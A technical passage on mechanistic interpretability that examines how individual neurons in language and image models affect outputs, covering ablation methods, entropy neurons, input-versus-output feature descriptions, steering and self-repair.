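These readings support a claim that can be proved for every possible input. If v_i ranks "part" first, then whenever the neuron's activation is positive, its direct effect raises the score of "part" more than that of any other token. A single matrix multiplication proves this. For a gated neuron, the ranking reverses whenever the activation is negative. However, the neuron's direct effect is only one term in a large sum. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical passage activated between 10% and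 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of passages, the top-ranked word for the layer as a whole was not the top-ranked word for any individual neuron in it.

Gerstner and Schütze compare a neuron's output weights with its own input weights instead of with the vocabulary. A neuron that writes in the direction it reads strengthens what is already in the stream, which they call enrichment. One that writes in the opposite direction weakens it, which they call depletion. An "orthogonal output" neuron writes at right angles to both of its input vectors, so it adds something different from what it detected. These labels come from the weights, but a neuron's effect can still change sign with the input. In one example, a neuron reads and writes the direction for "review", and its gate responds to signs that the next word is a verb. The neuron adds to "review" when those signs are present,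 but subtracts from it when there is weak evidence against a verb, because Swish then dips below zero.

### Rerunning the network

The direct effect leaves out everything that later layers do with the neuron's output. To include it, we can intervene: set the activation to a chosen value ã, recompute everything that depends on it, and compare the two outputs. In the notation that Ferrando and colleagues use, the total effect is

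$$\text{diff}\big(f(x),\ f(x \mid \text{do}(a = \tilde a))\big)$$

Here f(x) is the model's normal output, and "do" means we set the activation to ã. The comparison, diff, might be the change in the gap between two tokens' scores or in the model's loss.

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, starting from an altered input and restoring the neuron's activation from the original input. The two versions can give different results. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, removing one doesn't change the answer, but restoring one to a run where both are missing brings the answer back.

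An investigator can also measure a neuron's effect along only some routes through the network. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) did this for neurons in CLIP's image network in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. The neurons' direct effects were negligible, and their total effects were hard to interpret because other neurons compensate when one is removed, as a later section discusses. The researchers therefore isolated what they call the second-order effect. This is the part of a neuron's contribution that passes through later attention heads, the components that move information between positions, and then goes straight to the output.

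Replacing the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 29.6%. Replacing the activations themselves and letting the later layers recompute reduced it to 52.3%. Removing part of the neurons' influence did more damage than removing all of it, because the full intervention let later layers compensate. Any one neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of pictures. The same weights and pictures can therefore give three different answers to what a CLIP neuron does, depending on which of the neuron's routes to the output are included.

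### What to put in the neuron's place

An ablation removes a neuron's contribution by replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation uses its average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random.

The XOR network shows how much the choice matters. The mean of h1 over the four inputs is 0.25. The outputs below are for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), in that order, and the errors are averages over the four inputs.

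| Replacement for h1 | Outputs | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean (0.25) | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Value on (1,1), which is 1 | −2, −1, −1, 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Value on a random input | 0, 1, 1, 2 or −2, −1, −1, 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Zero ablation makes h1 look less important than mean ablation does when measured by absolute error, but more important when measured by squared error, because squaring gives more weight to the single large mistake on (1,1). The inputs on which h1 matters also depend on the replacement value. Setting h1 to zero makes the output wrong only on (1,1), while setting it to its value on (1,1) makes the output wrong on every other input.

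Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain such discrepancies by separating deletion, the loss of information that the activation carried about the input, from spoofing, the harm done by false information in the replacement. If we set h1 to 1 when the input is (0,0), later layers receive a signal from h1 that both inputs are 1 and a count of zero from h2. The network never produces that combination in ordinary use, so an error here is weak evidence of what h1 normally contributes.

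Zero can also be a misleading replacement. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as more aggressive than mean ablation. Components share one residual stream, so zeroing one that is irrelevant to a task can push later, relevant components outside their usual range. The mean is less disruptive because it preserves what the component adds to the stream on average. In the paper's experiments, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

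The two methods also reflect different ideas of what a function is. If a neuron's activation is 5 on every input, mean ablation leaves the network unchanged, so the neuron appears to do nothing, while zero ablation might wreck the output. On Cummins's account, a steady contribution can be as much a part of how the system works as a varying one, just as a table leg has a function without moving. But the neuron carries no information about the input, and someone interested in information would say that a constant could replace it.

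Li and Janson take the second view. They ask how well the model could have performed without the information in the component, and therefore choose the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x \mid \text{do}(a = c)),\ f(x)\big)$$

Here D is the set of inputs for the task, and the loss 𝓛 measures how far the altered output is from the normal one. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage on average. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

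In Li and Janson's test, that additional damage was most of the total. They ablated attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, rather than single neurons, while GPT-2 Small completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Zero ablation made a typical component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did.

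The components' order of importance also changed. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with the one it has on the same sentence with different names, and so leaves most of the context intact. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Whether one component matters more than another may therefore depend on the kind of ablation used.

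Optimal ablation answers Li and Janson's question well, but a component's importance still depends on more than the component itself. In the XOR network, the best constant for h1 is 0.25 under squared error and 0 under absolute error. Importance also depends on D. If the input (1,1) never occurs, h1 is always zero, so replacing it with zero has no effect. A proof about a neuron's effect would have to specify the replacement, the loss and the inputs, because none of these can be read from the weights.

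### Neurons that change the model's confidence

The vocabulary reading almost entirely misses the effect of some neurons in language models. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence. These neurons are in the last layer and have unusually large output weights, yet those weights barely favour any token over another. Training normally penalises large weights, so Stolfo and colleagues suspected that the neurons affected the output in some other way.

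A neuron can make the model less confident without favouring any token, because the model rescales the stream just before it computes the scores. Suppose two tokens have raw scores of 8 and 4, and the model divides both by a scale of 2. The final scores are 4 and 2, and if these are the only tokens, the first gets a probability of about 88%. Now suppose a neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. The raw scores are still 8 and 4, but the stream is larger. If its scale is now 4, the final scores are 2 and 1, and the first token's probability falls to about 73%.

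Stolfo and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 Small, where about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions have almost no influence on the scores. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these dimensions. To test the mechanism, they set neurons to their mean activation and measured the average absolute change in loss, once with the scale free to change and once with it held fixed. The two measurements differed substantially for six entropy neurons, but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed left only a small fraction of the effect. They also report entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

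Stolfo and colleagues tested one of the six, neuron 2378 in layer 11, by giving the model 100 tokens of text followed by an exact repeat. The model normally becomes very confident during the repeat. When they capped the neuron's activation there at its average from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been holding the model's confidence down. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents a large loss when the model is confidently wrong. The mechanism thus lets the neuron hedge the model's predictions, an effect that a list of the words it promotes would not reveal.

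This case also shows that the word "direct" is ambiguous. Stolfo and colleagues define a neuron's direct effect as its effect when the scale is held fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, define it as whatever reaches the output without passing through another component. They subtract a component's output from the final stream, recompute the scale and compare the scores. On that definition, a last-layer entropy neuron acts on the output directly, because no other component lies between them. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that the fixed-scale calculation differed from the recomputed one by 49% of the average effect.

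They also fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 that divide by a constant instead of a changing scale. For GPT-2 Small, the loss on held-out text was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a control model that kept the normal rescaling. In the altered models, the two calculations agree exactly and GPT-2's confidence neurons are inactive. Those neurons had a function only because of the rescaling step, which is not part of the neurons.

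If an entropy neuron's output weights lay entirely in directions that the unembedding ignores, and the model added no constants after rescaling, then changing the neuron's activation would multiply all the scores by the same positive number. The order of the tokens, including which comes first, could not change on any input, and one could prove this from the weights alone. Real entropy neurons only come close to this condition, so the order can change when two tokens are nearly tied.

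These neurons regulate confidence, but they may not explain every difference in it. Developers usually train a base model further to follow instructions, which often changes its confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified ten entropy neurons in each version by their output weights, found that the two sets largely overlapped, and concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain the change. The evidence seems too weak for that conclusion. Changes in earlier layers could make the same neuron activate more strongly after further training, and comparing output weights would not detect this.

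An accurate vocabulary reading can still suggest the wrong role for a neuron. Stolfo and colleagues describe a second group, token frequency neurons, which shift the model's predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the training text. Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M shifts them towards those frequencies. Its output weights suppress common words and promote rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average predicts common words more often than their frequency warrants, so the neuron corrects an excess that the rest of the network creates.

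## Whether the two descriptions agree

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and promotes the concept of war when it does. Someone who saw only the activating sentences would call it a business feature and might expect it to promote words like "profit", while someone who saw only its effect would call it a war feature and expect it to activate on accounts of battles. The two descriptions are compatible, because the feature promotes "war" in the business and social settings where people write about trade wars, bidding wars and culture wars.

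They use "feature" to mean either a neuron or a direction in the space of activations, such as those that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. Much of the evidence on whether the two descriptions agree is about SAE features and may not apply to neurons.

### Swapping a neuron's activation

Experiments on image networks gave early reasons to doubt that the two descriptions agree. Gerstner and Schütze cite a 2018 finding by Morcos and colleagues that neurons in good image models do not each respond to a single concept. In the ResNet-50 experiments from the first section, removing selective neurons from the early and intermediate layers did less damage than removing random ones, so a clear input-side description of a neuron did not indicate that the network depended on it.

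Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL by intervention as well as by observation. They did both because a neuron's activation can correlate with a concept without the model using that activation for anything.

Their intervention test starts from a task that the model always gets right and that depends on the concept. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, the task might be to complete "The year after 1990 is". The researchers run the model on a second sentence, say "The year after 2005 is", and record the neuron's activation. They then rerun the first sentence with the recorded activation in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2006 instead of 1991. The explanation claims that this works for every pair of sentences b and s in the test set:

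$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big), \qquad z = \text{the neuron's activation on } s$$

Here M is the model, and τ extracts its answer. Huang and colleagues report little to no causal effect of this kind, even for the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident.

If the model spread the year over ten neurons, swapping any one of them might change nothing. All ten would then fail the test, although each contributes. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that a neuron represents years by itself, but not against the claim that it helps to represent them. Huang and colleagues suspect that the important structure is spread out in this way, and they question whether neurons are the right unit of analysis.

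One of their observational results supports the same conclusion. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of neurons with similar explanations to recognise strings that fit an explanation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.60 with one neuron and 0.73 with sixteen. With randomly chosen neurons, it scored 0.29 with one and 0.69 with sixteen. Sixteen random neurons thus did almost as well as sixteen that GPT-4 had described as relevant.

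### Testing a description on both sides

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well a description fits the input and output sides of a feature (here, a neuron). For the input side, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The feature's highest activation in each sentence is recorded, and the description passes if the average is higher for the first five. This is a lenient standard, since a description unrelated to the feature would pass about half the time.

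The output test uses steering, which forces an activation to a high value to see how the model's writing changes. The researchers gave the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and let it continue each one for up to 25 tokens at each of four steering strengths. They did the same for two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then read the description and all three sets of texts and had to pick the set that matched, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

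The researchers compared three sources of evidence for writing descriptions. MaxAct uses top-activating examples, the standard procedure from an earlier section. VocabProj uses the vocabulary tokens that rank highest and lowest when compared with the feature's output vector. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. An explainer model turns each kind of evidence into a sentence or two. They also combined the sources, either by giving the explainer all the raw evidence or by joining the finished descriptions end to end.

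The experiments covered SAE features in Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, along with 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 80 from each layer. The neuron experiments also tested MaxAct++, a version of MaxAct that writes several candidate descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts activations. The table gives the share of neurons whose description passed. The output scores come from *Output-based feature description evaluation on Llama Instruct MLP features 3.1*, a page on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results.

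| Evidence behind the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| MaxAct++ | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three, raw evidence | 86.2% | 41.8% |
| All three, descriptions joined | 84.9% | 44.6% |

Descriptions from activating examples did well on the input test but barely better than guessing on the output test. If the judge either recognises the right texts or picks at random, the 36.9% score for MaxAct descriptions means that it recognised the right texts for about 5% of neurons, and the 45.8% score for VocabProj means about 19%. By this test, even the best method failed to capture most neurons' effects. Output scores were higher for SAE features on the residual stream, reaching about 66%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that features in the layers containing neurons are harder to steer because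 those layers change the stream only gradually.

They report that combining all three sources consistently beat any single one, apart from MaxAct++ on the input test. For Gemma-2, the gain was 6 to 10 points on both tests. For neurons, however, VocabProj alone scored 1.2 points higher than the best combination on the output test, though that is within the margin of error. The combined description is still the best compromise, since it is close to the top on the output test and far ahead of VocabProj on the input test.

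A combined description has an advantage because the model that writes test sentences can use the half about inputs, and the judge can match the half about outputs. The higher combined score shows that each half contains information the other lacks, but not that the explainer has found one function underlying both.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct (input) and VocabProj (output) descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features in Gemma-2. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23% the two covered different aspects that fitted together, such as business and war. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. They considered only descriptions that passed both tests, which probably made agreement more likely.

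Knowing what a feature promotes can help find what activates it. The researchers took 1,850 SAE features that had never activated on a large dataset and used their output-side descriptions and tokens to write up to 1,600 prompts for each. The prompts activated 62% of the features on the residual stream but only 9.1% of those in the layers that contain neurons. In most successful cases, one token after the start-of-text marker was enough. With so many attempts per feature, some successes may be luck, but what activates a feature and what it promotes seem more closely connected in the residual stream than in the layers that write to it.

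### What steering can miss

Steering from neutral prompts removes the conditions under which a feature normally acts. For example, the XOR network from earlier sections has the output h2 − 2·h1. If we force h1 to 5, the outputs on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) become −10, −9, −9 and −8. We learn correctly that h1 lowers the output. But we can't learn from this test that in ordinary use h1 does so only on (1,1), where it lowers the output from 2 to 0. Similarly, a feature that turns "bidding" into "bidding war" might have a different effect on the sentence "I think".

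The result of an intervention also depends on its strength. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose strengths that would shift the model's next-token probabilities by fixed amounts. This makes features comparable, but a feature with little ordinary influence has to be raised until it has a noticeable effect. The experiment then shows what would happen at an activation the model may never produce. In other experiments, the tested strengths may be too low. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of SAE features that needed a stronger push than any in the tested range varied from 2.7% in layer 20 of a model to 46% in layer 36. Those features would appear to do nothing, although a stronger push might have revealed an effect.

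Some effects are also hard to see in a few short texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their output-side methods can describe only what the vocabulary can express, so they may miss a feature that tracks position in a sentence. They also did not distinguish the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses. If a neuron suppresses the word "again", the effect of raising its activation is hard to see because most of the sample texts would not have contained the word anyway. The entropy neurons in the previous section are an extreme case, because they change the model's confidence while barely favouring any word.

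Despite these gaps, steering experiments offer some evidence that a clear trigger is a poor guide to a feature's effect. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found a negative correlation between several input-side scores and an intervention-based score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing SAE features by how closely their activations correlate with a behaviour is not the best way to produce that behaviour.

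Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, instead select features by an output score, which measures how well a feature's effect on the model's predictions matches the top tokens in its vocabulary reading. They steered each feature on 50 prompt openings and measured how often the model produced related words. Removing features with low output scores raised the average steering success, even in the later layers of two Gemma 2 models, where vocabulary readings might be expected to be reliable already.

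A later comparison was less favourable to the output score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested ways of choosing SAE features on 500 examples from a steering benchmark. Their own filter, which used descriptions of both the input and output sides, scored 30.5% higher overall than the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than no filter. This implies that the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter. How well a feature steers may therefore depend on more than either the input or output score measures.

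### Comparing what a neuron reads and writes

The methods above produce two descriptions in words and then compare them. Gerstner and Schütze compare the weights themselves, using the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A gated neuron reads with two vectors, w_in and w_gate, and writes with w_out. Treating a cosine beyond 0.5 in either direction as clearly different from zero gives six classes:

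| cos(w_in, w_out) | w_gate along the line of w_out | w_gate roughly at right angles to w_out |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Clearly negative | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Near zero | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Only the absolute value of the gate's cosine matters, because flipping the signs of w_in and w_out together doesn't change the neuron. In the conditional classes, the gate responds to something other than what the neuron strengthens or weakens. A proportional change neuron writes along the direction its gate detects, by an amount that depends on w_in.

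The classes correspond to a fact about every input, which follows from the formula for a gated neuron. Leaving aside the rescaling of the stream, the neuron changes the stream's component along w_in by

$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot (a\,w_{\text{out}}) = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}})$$

If w_in·w_out and w_gate·x are both positive, the neuron's output along w_in has the same sign as w_in·x, so the neuron strengthens the component it read, whether positive or negative. If w_in·w_out is negative instead, the neuron weakens that component, or reverses it if the change is large enough. When w_gate·x is negative, the two cases are swapped, as in the previous section's "review" example. This is a short proof of how the neuron's output relates to its input, but it covers only directions and not what they mean.

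Gerstner and Schütze give the example of neuron 4737 in layer 28 of the language model OLMo-7B, which is an enrichment neuron. It activates when the stream already points towards "review" as the next word, for instance on the line break after a description of an e-book, and it promotes "review" further. Its input-side and output-side descriptions therefore agree.

Neuron 9634 in layer 31 is a depletion neuron for "again". Many of its strongest positive activations are on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead", where it may keep the model from predicting the similar word "again". Both descriptions would mention "again", but with opposite signs. The depletion label also doesn't always hold, since after "once", where "again" is plausible, the gate value is slightly negative and the neuron makes "again" more likely.

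Across 12 Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early layers and negative in the final ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of neurons wrote along a direction they read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and over 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Gerstner and Schütze propose that early-middle layers add related information to a concept, such as "Dublin" to "Ireland", while late layers remove what the next word doesn't require, but they had not yet tested this by ablation. Earlier work on GPT-2, which has no gates, found depletion mostly in early layers, so the pattern may be specific to gated models.

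Angles between weights do not reliably measure whether the weights agree in meaning. The vectors (1,0) and (0,1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1,1). A neuron can use two such vectors to check for the same concept twice, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Neuron 4180 in layer 29 belongs to the orthogonal output class, but it promotes "there" when the stream suggests that a word for a place should follow. Someone comparing the two descriptions in words would probably say they agree.

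### Splitting one neuron into channels

A cosine also treats each weight vector as a single thing, although a polysemantic neuron may combine several concepts in one vector. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate them using only the model's weights. Their method, ROTATE, looks for nearby vectors that affect a few tokens strongly and most tokens hardly at all. It measures this with kurtosis, which is high when a set of numbers has a few extreme values:

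$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left(\frac{z_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here z lists the scores that a vector gives to the V tokens in the vocabulary, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To check that kurtosis is a useful signal, Avrahamy and colleagues looked at neurons that other researchers had identified as promoting a single concept. In Llama-2-7B, the median neuron of this kind had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

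Starting from a weight vector w, ROTATE learns a reflection, which changes w's direction but not its length. It adjusts the new vector v to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

where U is the unembedding matrix and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The kurtosis term favours vectors with a few extreme tokens, and the cosine term keeps v close to the original neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues call the result a vocabulary channel. The method then masks the tokens that contributed most and searches again, up to 50 times for each weight vector in the main experiments. Together, the channels largely reconstruct the original vector, with a cosine above 0.95.

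The tests covered 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and of Gemma-2-2B-it. For each input-side channel, a language model wrote sentences that matched the channel's description and sentences that did not. A channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more, and 46% to 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer. The best comparison method, which used SAE features, reached 34% to 49%, and random channels reached 17% to 25%. Another test measured how much of a neuron's behaviour the channels cover. A judge picked the correct channel description out of five for 49% to 60% of the neuron's top activations, where guessing would give 20%.

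Avrahamy and colleagues also removed channels one at a time. Removing the input-side channel that best matched a text brought the neuron's activation on that text close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. This result follows partly from the procedure, which assigns each text to the channel with the largest dot product and then deletes that channel's contribution to the activation. On the output side, they had the model translate the neuron's output vector into words. Removing a channel made its own tokens 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with wide variation.

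In head-to-head comparisons on 150 Llama neurons, a judge usually preferred descriptions assembled from channels to those from MaxAct++. The channel descriptions won 63% to 69% of the time for inputs ranked 100 to 500 by activation, and roughly tied with a combination of MaxAct and VocabProj on the very highest activations. The judge chose only which description better explained why the neuron activated, so the results are evidence of how well the descriptions cover the neuron's inputs, not its effects. ROTATE finds the channels without data, but the researchers used activating examples as well as tokens to describe them.

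The work also shows that different inputs can activate a neuron through different input-side channels, but each time the neuron activates, it writes all its output-side channels at once. A neuron that activates on either cats or contracts and promotes both "soft" and "signed" cannot promote only "soft" for cats and only "signed" for contracts, because its activation is a single number and the direction of w_out is fixed. Later layers may respond to only one of the two, depending on what else is in the stream.

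### The trigger and the effect together

Liu and colleagues propose that a feature's function is the mapping from what activates it to what it promotes. If a feature activates on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", its function is to turn talk of cats into affectionate language. They built an agent that describes the feature's inputs, its outputs and the connection between them, then revises whichever description fails its test. By default, the agent intervenes on texts that activate the feature, at the token where the activation is highest, which avoids the problem of steering from neutral prompts.

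Of 250 SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, 215 had input and output descriptions that both passed. Liu and colleagues sorted these by how the two descriptions were related:

| Relation | Share | Example trigger | Example effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different concepts with a supported link | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
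| No established link | 7.0% | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The share with matching descriptions is lower than the 41% that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, but the categories differ, and someone has to decide when two concepts count as the same.

These mismatches between trigger and effect are weak evidence that most features, and by extension most neurons, have no single function. A smoke alarm responds to smoke and produces noise, and it still has a function. A neuron that promoted only what it detected would add little new information to the stream. Huang and colleagues' doubts about neurons as units do lend some support to the view that most neurons have no single function, as does their finding that swapping one activation rarely changes the answer. The mismatches also show that a one-word label for a neuron can't be expected to describe both its trigger and its effect.

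The trigger-and-effect account fits the arithmetic well. A neuron's direct contribution is a(x)·w_out, where a(x) determines when and how strongly the neuron writes, and w_out is the fixed direction it writes in. The account also allows for a specific kind of failure, in which a neuron activates on the right inputs but has the wrong effect, or the reverse.

However, Liu and colleagues also require a coherent connection in meaning between the two descriptions. A language model scores this connection from 1 to 5. On 40 features, two researchers agreed with the model's pass decisions 95% and 92.5% of the time. This shows that people and the model find the same connections plausible, but it doesn't show that the network relies on them. One feature activates on "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "cruel", and Liu and colleagues explain the link by saying that isolation evokes negative feelings.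 That may be right, but an imaginative judge can connect many pairs of concepts. Pairing each feature's trigger with the effects of an unrelated feature would show how often the model finds a link by chance.

If we don't require a coherent connection between what activates a neuron and what it promotes, "activates on 'progress' and promotes British spellings" is as valid a function as any other. Every neuron then has a function, so saying that a neuron has one is uninformative. This may be acceptable for a proof, because we can check the pair but not whether the connection is coherent. The description still isn't guaranteed to be unique, since a neuron with dozens of channels has many triggers and effects, which people could summarise differently.

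In the small XOR network, the two descriptions together can state h1's function exactly as "when both inputs are 1, subtract 2 from the output". But we can call the subtraction a correction only because h2's value is 2 when both inputs are 1.

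## How the rest of the network changes a neuron's effect

In the XOR network, raising h1 from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 2 on every input, because the network adds its two neurons' contributions. In most networks, later layers apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU to such sums, so the same change in a neuron can change the output a lot on one input and not at all on another.

A neuron's equation and output weights stay fixed once training ends. What varies is how much its activation changes the output. For an input x, we can define the effect of moving the activation from a₀ to a₁ as

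$$E_x(a_0 \to a_1) = f(x \mid \text{do}(a = a_1)) - f(x \mid \text{do}(a = a_0))$$

Both terms use the same x, so neurons in earlier layers and in the same layer keep their values, while those in later layers respond to the change. This is the total effect from an earlier section. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines it as an effect "in a context", where the context is the prompt.

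To see where the context enters, suppose the neuron feeds a single later layer of ReLU neurons, and the network adds up their activations with weights v_j. Then

$$E_x(a_0 \to a_1) = \sum_j v_j\,\big[\text{ReLU}(s_j a_1 + r_j) - \text{ReLU}(s_j a_0 + r_j)\big]$$

Here s_j is how strongly our neuron's output feeds into later neuron j, and r_j is the rest of j's input, including its constant. The weights fix s_j and v_j, but r_j depends on the other activations and changes with the network's input.

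### One context variable

The simplest case has one later neuron. Let c be a third input to the network, either 0 or 1, and let

$$z = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + c - 1)$$

When c = 0, the output z is 0 whether h1 is 0 or 1, so h1 has no effect. When c = 1, z equals h1, so raising h1 from 0 to 1 raises z by 1. If c could also be 0.5, the effect would be 0.5. Nothing about h1 itself differs between these cases, but an investigator who tested only inputs with c = 0 would conclude that h1 is useless.

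When h1 and c are both 1, their individual effects also don't add up to the output. Setting either to 0 removes the whole output, so each has an effect of 1, even though the output is only 1. We need a further rule for sharing credit to divide the output between them.

### Where context enters a transformer

In a gated neuron, one reading of the stream multiplies another, so the gate acts as a context variable for anything the other weights read. Suppose an earlier neuron writes a vector that a later gated neuron picks up through w_in but not through w_gate. Leaving aside rescaling, each extra unit of the earlier neuron's activation changes the later one's by

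$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}})$$

where w_out belongs to the earlier neuron. If w_in·w_out is 1, the change is about +1.76 when the gate value is 2 and about −0.27 when the gate value is −1. The earlier neuron writes the same vector in both cases, and its effect on the later neuron changes sign.

Normalisation, the rescaling of the stream, also ties a neuron's effect to whatever else is in the stream, as earlier sections described. Attention determines whether the neuron's vector reaches the place where the model makes its prediction. A neuron active at token j writes to the stream at position j, but the model predicts the next word from the stream at the last position. As Ferrando and colleagues set out, an attention head at position i collects vectors from position j with a weight α_ij and passes them through a fixed matrix W_OV. It therefore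 delivers

$$\alpha_{ij}\,a\,w_{\text{out}} W_{OV}$$

of the neuron's output, again leaving aside rescaling. The matrix is the same for every input, while α_ij depends on how well the two positions match and on what else the head could attend to. If every head gives position j a weight near zero, the neuron has almost no effect on the prediction, however strongly it activates. Its output can also change the weights themselves by altering what the heads compare.

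A gated neuron reverses its contribution when its activation changes sign. Gerstner and Schütze describe neuron 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B, which acts when the residual stream does not already point towards "when" as the next word. If the stream contains signs of a time-related word, the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "when". Without those signs, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. Avrahamy and colleagues give an example of a neuron whose activation is +2.76 on code containing comparisons and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence beginning "Still, it wasn't until 1817". Their analysis of the weights correctly predicted both signs.

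In at least some models, a neuron's negative range affects the model's behavior. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that zeroing only the negative inputs to the activation curve in certain neurons sharply reduced performance on grammar tests, with comparatively little damage to other tasks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), one neuron has the English pronoun "it" among its strongest positive examples and Russian nouns and pronouns among its negative ones.

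This kind of reversal is easier to handle in a proof than the others because the neuron's own equation gives the sign of its activation from x. Accounting for the effects of later gates, rescaling and attention requires a claim about the rest of the network.

### When later components compensate

Later components can also respond to an ablation in ways that hide its effect, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a Chinchilla-family language model with about 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole layer with its output on other prompts, then measured the score of the token that the intact model ranked first.

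In most layers, an ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone would have done, even though later layers also lost an input. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the lost direct effect and the compensation accounted for 92% of the variance.

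Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing with smaller components and ordinary text. They ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using a million tokens of general training text for many of the experiments. Their measure is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

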